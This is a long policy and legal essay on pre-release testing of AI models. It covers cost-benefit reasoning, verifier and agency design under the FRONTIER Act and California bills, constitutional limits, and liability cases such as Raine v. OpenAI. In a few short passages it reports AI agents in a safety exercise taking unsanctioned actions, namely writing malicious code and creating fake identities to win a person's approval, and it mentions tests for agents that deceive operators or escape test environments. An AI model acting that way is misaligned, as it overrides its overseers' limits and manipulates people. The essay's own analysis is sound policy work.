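Unreliable tests don't by themselves make a release condition a bad idea. A smoke alarm that misses half of all fires may still be worth having, depending on how often fires happen, how much damage they do and how often the alarm goes off for burnt toast. The same reasoning gives a rough inequality for AI models. A condition does more good than harm if

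p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × B + C

p is the chance that a model is dangerous, d is the share of dangerous models the tests detect, and H is the harm a dangerous model would do. The left side is the expected harm the condition prevents per model. On the right, f is the share of safe models the tests wrongly block, B is the loss from blocking one, and C is the cost of testing and delay, which falls on every model. The numbers below are invented, and the two cases differ only in p.

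| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous (p) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm from a dangerous model (H) | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| False-block rate (f) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss from blocking a safe model (B) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of testing and delay (C) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $1 billion | $50 million |
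| Expected cost | $296 million | $300 million |
| Worth it? | Yes | No |

The condition's expected benefit equals its cost when about one model in 170 is dangerous, and nobody can estimate p nearly that precisely. Better tests wouldn't necessarily settle whether the condition is worth its cost. In the first case, the condition would still just about pay for itself if the detection rate fell to 15%. In the second, even tests that caught every dangerous model would prevent only $100 million of expected harm, well short of the cost. People who disagree about a release condition may therefore agree about the quality of the tests but disagree about how likely and how bad a catastrophe is.

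Even in the first case, the tests would make many errors. Out of 1,000 models, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. The tests would block 10 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, so about nine in ten blocked models would be safe, and their developers would be right to complain. Of the 892 models that passed, 10 would be dangerous. A pass would therefore lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 1.1%, which is useful but far from proof that the model is safe.

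If people treat a pass as a certificate of safety, they may give the model more freedom and watch it less. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where staff found Mythos Preview more reliable than earlier models and began giving it wider access and less supervision. The inequality does not include this effect. In the first case, if misplaced trust caused the dangerous models that passed to do about 70% more harm, almost all of the net benefit would be lost.

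The detection rate should also exclude models that developers would have held back without a law. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, so a legal condition would have added nothing there. Suppose that in the first case companies would voluntarily stop four-fifths of the dangerous models that the tests detect. The law then adds only 10 percentage points of detection and prevents $200 million of expected harm, less than its $296 million cost. But companies that already test would bear part of that cost without the law, so its benefit could be more or less than its added cost.

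The harm prevented by holding back a model depends on what other companies do. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model with about the same hacking skill went on sale within weeks, so the restriction prevented less harm than one covering both models would have. This favours a rule that binds every developer over a promise by one. The harm prevented also depends on how easily a company can undo a release. For a hosted model, it is only the harm that would occur before someone notices and acts, which took a few days with GPT-4o. For published weights, it includes all the harm that would follow the release.

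C should include accidents, because testing a dangerous model can cause harm. AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, The News reported. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to get a person to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm. It had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, which OpenAI said may have contributed.

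Better evidence about d would help most in close cases. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see California's SB 53 as a way to gather such evidence. They accept that waiting for it leaves people exposed, though a rule adopted too early may entrench methods that don't work. The incident reports that SB 53 requires would be especially useful if they recorded which tests the model had passed before release, so that regulators could start to count the problems those tests missed.

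## Who decides, and how the decision is enforced

Current tests rarely settle whether a model is safe, so someone has to judge what the results mean. A law could leave that judgment to the developer, a licensed private verifier, a government agency or a court.

| Decider | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Highest, since it can see everything | Days | Reads doubtful evidence in its own favour |
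| Licensed verifier | Partial, if the developer chooses and pays it | High, if it can recruit | Weeks | Competes for customers by being lenient |
| Government agency | Independent of the developer, but not of politicians | Limited by pay and staff numbers | Weeks or months | Falls behind, or gives in to political pressure |
| Court | Strongest | Weakest on technical questions | Months or years, though an urgent injunction can take days | Acts after the harm |

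### Developers and private verifiers

California's SB 53 comes close to self-certification, because each company writes the framework it must follow. Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies with a bare document describing its practices in general terms, although its founder, Elon Musk, often warns about superintelligence. Under SB 53, a company could even declare that it does almost nothing about these risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Still, a developer knows its own model best and can act fastest. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview from the public without waiting for an order.

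A private verifier is outside the company, but the developer usually chooses and pays it. Illinois's SB 315 works this way. Bullock expects auditors there to compete over who causes their customers the least trouble, and thinks the state lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing programme for technology companies based elsewhere. Strict verifiers won't help much if a developer can hire a lenient one instead.

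The FRONTIER Act tries to control this with a federal licence for verifiers. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would write conflict-of-interest rules and approve each verifier's methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

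Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers to be careful. The bill makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But this much immunity leaves losing their licence as the main penalty for carelessness, and an agency that has licensed only two or three verifiers may be reluctant to lose one.

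### Delegated checking and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows how delegated checking can fail even under an experienced regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf, largely because it's short of staff. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

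The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated certification work.

The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. In the early design, it could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at low speeds, but important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and false readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

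After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the worldwide fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash.

The people best placed to notice the danger worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees who did delegated work for the FAA and answered the survey reported possible undue pressure. The FAA had delegated so much of the work that it no longer knew what to ask about. Part of its assessment also applied to an earlier version of the software, much as AISI's results for GPT-5.5 applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

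A licensed AI verifier would depend less on the company it checks than a Boeing employee does, since it would have other clients and would report to the government directly. The agency overseeing it would still need enough experts of its own to notice a bad report. Delegation can coexist with a good safety record. Major US airlines went more than nine years, from 2009 to 2018, without a passenger death in an accident while the FAA was delegating heavily. But Boeing's delegates checked designs against detailed rules built up over decades, whereas an AI verifier would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

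### Agencies and courts

A government agency has no customers to lose, can use classified information, and can compare different companies' models. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the resources and constitutional position to handle the most serious national security risks, and that it should start building expertise now because doing so takes years.

An agency independent of developers can still depend on politicians. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary on emergency orders but would have the final say. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Another secretary might be too eager to act, perhaps against a company that had criticised the president.

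Judges are better protected from that kind of pressure, and in court each side can challenge the other's evidence. But a court can't search for dangerous models itself. Under a law like SB 1047, the attorney general would have to sue, and before release the developer would have most of the evidence. Judges are also better at deciding whether an agency followed its own rules than whether a model could help someone make a virus.

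For these reasons, it makes sense for verifiers to investigate, an agency to decide and courts to review. The FRONTIER Act roughly does this, although the agency would issue its decision as an emergency order instead of an approval.

### Enforcement under the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the largest developers to give their verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier must report at least every six months, which is slow for companies that release several models in one season, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to send a further report. If it decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

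If the verifier instead finds the safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent catastrophe, the developer must respond to the findings, but the bill contains no fine for inadequate safeguards. Bullock criticised the June draft for the same weakness, since a company might follow the required procedure in full without making any meaningful change.

The size of this gap depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material". A secretary could argue that any serious existing risk is "present", which would make the emergency power much broader than its name suggests, though a court might reject that reading.

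An emergency order would start as a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger were too imminent. If the secretary served an order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the order would lapse on 15 April at the latest unless a final order had replaced it. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, after showing the developer the information behind the order. The secretary would bear the burden of proof and would also appoint the hearing officer, if there is one.

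A final order lasts up to 90 days and requires written findings. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The judge can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge checks whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. Disagreeing with the secretary's decision is not enough to overturn it. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

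Under the bill, no court could review the evidence for a provisional order until a final order followed, though a developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. Important restrictions can be short. The government's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and its restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13, so under the bill both could have ended before a judge looked at the evidence. The bill would at least have given Anthropic reasons and a hearing. Bullock objects that the company had no due process in June, and that the government used powers not designed for AI.

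The bill makes this procedure the only federal route for restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk, so a company could sue to block any other federal restriction imposed on those grounds. But officials might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting or verification rules, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. The smallest company required to have a verifier would earn about $4.6 million a day, so the $1 million fine would take about a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine is less than 1% of daily revenue, and the $10 million fine is about 7%. Such a company might rationally pay the fine to keep a very profitable model on sale. The criminal penalty is harder to treat as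 a business expense, because anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Penalties also depend on someone discovering the violation. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That seems a serious omission, since employees may be the only people who know that a company hid a test result from its verifier.

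Trahan's November revision, which came out first as a summary, may already have changed some of this. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

### Cantwell's framework and California's December bills

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would give the government a larger part in testing. NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and private testers would check the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide suggested to Roll Call that national security experts could test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. Continuous testing would catch changes that a single check before release would miss. But Cantwell has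 left open how the rules would be enforced, and without enforcement a developer could release a model even if it failed the tests.

In December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would require developers to assess and deal with severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state would assign evaluators to large developers so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones. California's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

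The auditors would work inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). A resident auditor could notice a change on the day engineers made it, which might have helped with MCAS. The auditor could also watch internal use, where some of the worst incidents with Mythos Preview happened. But auditors who spend every day with the same engineers may start to see things their way. Having the state assign auditors reduces the financial pressure to side with the company, and rotating them could reduce the social pressure.

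The bill would also extend California's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). A companion bill from state Senator Josh Becker, SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risk. The emergency office could cap the computing power developers use for frontier research, or delay their internal use of models that automate that research. The legislators said the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

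These are large powers for an office that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. California has begun to build some of the expertise the office would need. On 31 August the legislature approved SB 813, MLex (2026) reported. Under the bill, the state would set qualifications and standards for independent verifiers, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. An expert quoted by CIO Dive cautioned that safety audits work best against a defined standard, which nobody has yet written for the hardest questions.

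### Deadlines and staff

Under OpenAI's plan, the release condition lapses if the government misses a deadline, so its effectiveness depends on whether the agency has enough staff to meet that deadline. CAISI carried out about 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month.

If a new law required six evaluations a month and CAISI's capacity stayed the same, four of every six models would go on sale unexamined. Tests that detected half of the dangerous models they covered would then detect only one in six of all dangerous models.

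In the earlier example with a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, the condition had a net benefit of about $704 million per model. If only a third of the models are examined but every developer still waits for the deadline, the net benefit falls to about $168 million. The real loss could be larger, because a developer with something to hide could submit its model in the agency's busiest month.

More staff would help, but an agency would need four full-time reviewers per model to complete a review like that of Google DeepMind's safety case in 30 days. Six models would require 24 reviewers, not counting anyone needed to run new tests.

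Congress made up to $10 million available to CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 fiscal year. The $100 million a year in the June draft would have been ten times as much, and the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, according to Bullock. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill later that month to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The July FRONTIER Act gives the main regulatory work to the Under Secretary, but the only dedicated funding in its text is a fee to cover the cost of registering developers.

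Reversing the default, so that a missed deadline blocks the release, would protect the public from unexamined models but make safe ones wait. If the agency could evaluate two models a month and six arrived, the queue would grow by four every month. A better rule might let most models go ahead at the deadline but hold back any that scored above a dangerous capability level in the developer's own tests. Developers would then have a reason to underrate their models, so a verifier would need to check the classification. Developers could also pay fees that rose with the number of evaluations, which would let the agency hire more people as its work increased.

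### Federal law and state law

Congress can override state laws, and the federal bills would use that power in different ways. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call. Bullock would accept federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting that replaced only state rules on the same subjects, but thought a court would probably read the draft more broadly.

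The FRONTIER Act is closer to that exchange. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's preemption covers the same subjects that the bill regulates. But the preemption has no expiry date, and it could block state rules as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish a framework. The duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin, and states still couldn't impose their own verifier requirement.

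The bill would almost certainly displace the ASSURE Act's assigned evaluators, since it covers any state requirement for outside assessment of catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the bill would also displace the power of California's emergency office to suspend a model. A suspension order isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, and the bill's limit on other emergency powers applies only to federal officials. California might therefore still be able to suspend a model after federal officials had declined to do so.

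A single federal system would give companies one set of rules and bring scarce experts together. It would also leave no other regulator to step in if the federal agency did little. That risk would be easier to accept if federal law overrode state laws only once the federal rules were working.

Even without a federal law, the Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in other states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state, although most of the farms affected were elsewhere. California would have a stronger case for regulating AI companies headquartered there.

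### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment is probably the biggest legal obstacle to an American approval system. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Model weights are harder to classify. Researchers share and learn from them, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way they would read a program, and most people download weights to run them.

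In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government defending a rule on weights would rely heavily on that reasoning. The law on a model's outputs is even less settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

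If weights or outputs are speech, requiring permission before release looks like a prior restraint, which courts usually treat as the most suspect kind of limit on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor had the burden of proof and decided quickly, and a court could promptly review the decision. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would do well on the burden of proof but badly on prompt review, because a developer might wait 45 days before a judge could examine the evidence.

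Congress must also give an agency some principle to guide its decisions. Courts have rarely struck down a law for failing to do so, and in 2025 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a federal telephone subsidy programme. Telling the agency to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk would probably be enough. Giving a private verifier the power to forbid a release would be legally riskier, since the Court has long objected to laws that let private parties regulate others. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by having verifiers report and the secretary decide. Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, so if Congress wants an agency to be able to withhold approval, it would need to say so clearly.

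Due process is a smaller obstacle. The government normally has to give notice and a hearing before it takes something valuable, but it can act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy spoiled food before its owner had a hearing. An order against a dangerous model could rely on the same principle if a fair hearing followed soon after.

Supporters of licensing can argue that a well-written law would survive these objections. It would regulate what a machine can do, such as design a working pathogen, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Preventing mass deaths is among the strongest public interests a court could consider. If the law covered only the most capable models, set a published standard, and provided a short deadline and quick appeals, it would resemble aircraft certification more than censorship.

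Opponents reply that people use these models to write, learn and argue, so a licence for a model is more like a licence for a printing press. They add that the harm a licence is meant to prevent is only predicted. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents, even though the government predicted serious damage to national security. Opponents also argue that a standard as loose as "benefits outweigh risks" would let an official use safety as a pretext to punish a company for the political slant of its chatbot's answers.

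The supporters' argument seems stronger for a hosted service and a narrow test of weapons capability, because the company could still offer everything else the model does. It is weaker for open weights, because a refusal would stop researchers from sharing their work at all. This is a problem for supporters of a release condition, because stopping a release beforehand matters most for open weights.

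## The duty of care and testing before release

Most of the constitutional objections apply to laws that stop a release in advance. An older method in American law lets a developer release what it likes but makes it pay for harm it should have prevented. That method already applies to AI companies and gives them a reason to test their models even where no statute requires it.

The main legal claim is negligence, which has four elements. The developer must have owed the injured person a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. It must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would. The person must have suffered actual damage, usually an injury, a death or a loss of property, and the breach must have caused it.

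Testing bears mainly on breach and causation. Skipping an obvious test can be a breach, but the injured person also has to show that the test would probably have found the fault and led a reasonable developer to fix it. Current tests miss so many faults that a developer can sometimes fairly argue that more testing would have made no difference.

Negligence law doesn't work as a release condition because a claim requires damage. If a company releases a completely untested model and nobody gets hurt, nobody can sue it for negligence, even if another company that was just as careless has to pay damages because its model hurt someone.

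People can also sue under product liability law for a defective design or a failure to warn. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed against OpenAI on behalf of a dead teenager's parents, sets out California's rules. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Liability for a defective design is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A chatbot could be defective even after a year of excellent testing, and the testing would help its developer only if the developer found the defect in time to remove it.

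The duty to warn covers dangers that were "known or knowable" given the science of the time. Because it includes knowable dangers, a company can't avoid the duty by choosing not to look for them. This partly offsets the temptation to test less so that a plaintiff's lawyer has fewer bad results to find.

### How much testing is reasonable

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the worker who should have been aboard was away. Deciding who should pay, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

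B < P × L

For a decision about more testing, P is how much the testing lowers the probability of harm. Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot with a 10% chance of having a fault that makes it respond dangerously to people in crisis during long conversations. The fault would cause deaths and injuries valued at $1 billion. Each extra week of testing would cost $20 million, mostly in delayed sales, and would have a 50% chance of finding the fault if it was still there.

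| Extra week | Chance that the week finds a fault | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Does the developer owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Second | 2.5% | $25 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Third | 1.25% | $12.5 million | $20 million | No |

The developer has a duty to test for two extra weeks. If it finds nothing in that time, it can release the chatbot, even though the fault may still be there. If people then died, a court that applied the formula correctly would find no negligence, but the victims' families might still win on strict liability for a defective design.

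The answer depends on whose costs count. If customers use a rival's chatbot during the third week, the rival gains much of what the developer loses, and the cost to society might be only $10 million. If society's costs are what count, the developer owes the third week of testing too. Fear of losing customers to a competitor is therefore a weaker excuse for cutting tests short than it may seem to the company. But a delay also deprives users of any help the chatbot would have given them, which weakens the case for waiting.

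Courts seldom put numbers into the formula. Judges usually tell jurors to compare the company with a reasonably careful one, and jurors make that comparison after someone has been hurt, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before release.

Testing as much as everyone else in the industry may not protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had picked up the storm warning by radio and taken shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply working radios, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

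Industry practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer that tested far less than its rivals would struggle to defend its testing. But if every developer tested its chatbots with single questions, a court could still ask why none of them had simulated the long conversations that people were having. The court could expect only "available" precautions, though. A radio was cheap and known to work, whereas a test that researchers proposed last month may be expensive and unproven.

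### Garcia and Raine

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first big American case to apply these ideas to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot from Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and that its makers had released a dangerous product without adequate safeguards.

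In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the claims proceed. She declined to treat the chatbot's words as speech, and she allowed product liability claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in it. This mattered because companies often argue that software is a service, and the strict liability rules apply only to products. Some would call those rules "highly punitive", according to George Mason University (2026) slides on chatbot liability.

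The judge also let claims against Google and the app's founders go ahead. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Garcia, the judge found sufficient allegations that Google had significantly helped the company and had actually known of the harms. A large company that funds a smaller one or supplies its computing may therefore have its own reason to ask how the product was tested.

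At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused the boy's death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what testing or safeguards the company owed him. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, adds that courts have rejected chatbot companies' use of Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

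Pre-release testing is more central to *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents sued that August. They allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Sam Altman moved the launch to 13 May, the day before a Google event. Citing press reports, they say that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

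In their complaint, the parents also object to the kind of test OpenAI used. GPT-4o scored 100% on one measure of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, and the parents infer that OpenAI tested it on one question at a time. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns, it scored 73.5%. Harder questions could explain part of the drop. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

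In its answer in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pointed to suicidal thoughts he had described having for several years before he used ChatGPT and, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, blamed his "misuse" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported.

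The shortened testing may be harder to link to the death than the parents' other allegations. GPT-4o had been available for eleven months when their son died. The parents allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its instructions on self-harm, once just before the launch and again in February 2025. If the chatbot was following the new instructions, the fault lay in a choice OpenAI had already made, and longer testing would have helped only if the results had led the company to reverse it. The parents also make a claim about monitoring after release, alleging that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, yet no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

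The 73.5% score is better evidence on testing, because it suggests that a more realistic test would have found a problem. But OpenAI published it fifteen months after the launch. A jury would have to decide, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper*, whether the better method had been available in time. It probably had, at least in a simple form, since any tester could have kept a conversation going for an hour.

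In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI under one judge (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026; National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) expected three new suits to join them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet on how much testing OpenAI owed its users.

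Other cases concern people who never used the chatbot. After a man killed his mother and then himself, separate suits were filed over the two deaths. In April, a federal judge refused to pause the suit over his death while the state case over hers went on (Daily Journal, 2026). A widow has also sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow's lawyers dispute the company's free-speech defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI wins on foreseeability, developers could face little liability when a user employs a model to harm other people, which is also how a biological or cyber catastrophe would probably happen.

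State governments are relying on consumer law instead. On 14 October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a further allegation that the company rushed from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state that sues over false advertising can argue about what the company promised and what it knew, without having to prove that a particular test would have saved a particular person. But a company could reduce its risk of such a suit by promising less about safety.

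### Suits that ask a court to act first

Courts can sometimes issue an injunction before harm happens. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks. His former girlfriend said that he had used the chatbot to harass her and that she was in immediate danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The case involved an identified person, a specific threat and a remedy that affected one account.

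Suppose a nonprofit asked a California court to stop every large AI company from developing its most advanced models. To sue under the state's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

A judge who agreed with the nonprofit would also have to decide what the companies must prove before resuming development, and no statute sets a standard. An order that halted development regardless of test results would be closer to a ban than to a release condition.

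### Duties written into statute

Congress could create a duty of care that doesn't depend on an injury. In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, were negotiating one for developers of the most advanced models. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of models it considered unsafe.

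The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send auditors to test its products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a later Reuters story. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". A jury in a negligence case decides that after the harm, but under this proposal an official would have to decide it beforehand, possibly with a release date approaching.

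Joining the two powers raises a problem that rarely arises in ordinary negligence law. A developer might take every known precaution and still have a model that could help someone kill a million people, because nobody has found a good enough safeguard. If the government could block only careless developers, this model would go on sale. A possible answer under the Hand formula is to count waiting as a precaution. The developer would then have to weigh the danger against the whole value of releasing the model, instead of against the cost of another week's testing.

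Another unsettled point was whether the government would have to go to court to block a model, or the developer would have to go to court to challenge a government order blocking it. In the first case, the developer could release the model in the meantime. In the second, the model would stay off the market until a judge lifted the order. Stan reported that the negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it.

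The talks had stalled by late September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. President Trump had already suggested that existing powers were enough, so even if senators had agreed on a bill, it might not have become law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue when developers' "failure to exercise reasonable care" causes harm, including mental anguish and emotional distress as well as physical injury, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. The bill would settle whether software is a product, an argument Garcia's lawyers had to win in court. It wouldn't require testing before release, but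 developers would want good test records to defend themselves. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed another draft to make such suits easier (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the LEAD Act would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI. It makes the same objection to Hawley's other bill of that week, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. That bill would fine a developer $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying with the federal evaluation programme, even if the model hurt nobody, whereas under the LEAD Act a developer would owe nothing until someone suffered harm.

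### Liability compared with prior regulation

The economist Steven Shavell compared legal liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because it lets each company choose its own precautions. It works badly when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell also found that administrative costs are often lower under liability, since courts act only when someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check safe products too.

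A developer usually knows far more about harms to users than an official could, because it can see how people use the chatbot and where conversations go wrong. An official writing rules in 2023 might have required tests for insults and false claims and never thought of emotional dependence. A developer may not act on what it knows, as when OpenAI's staff discussed sycophancy but didn't test for it. The prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to act.

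Large developers can also pay for most of these harms. Even a $100 million verdict for one death would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions. The bigger weakness is that many victims never sue. A family may not know about the conversations, or may not want to spend years in court. In the earlier example, the first extra week of testing prevents $50 million of expected harm. If only one victim in five recovers damages, the developer saves just $10 million by testing, less than the $20 million the test costs. Punitive damages, which the Raines are seeking, can make up some of the difference. Chat records also help by preserving the kind of evidence that pollution victims, for example, rarely have.

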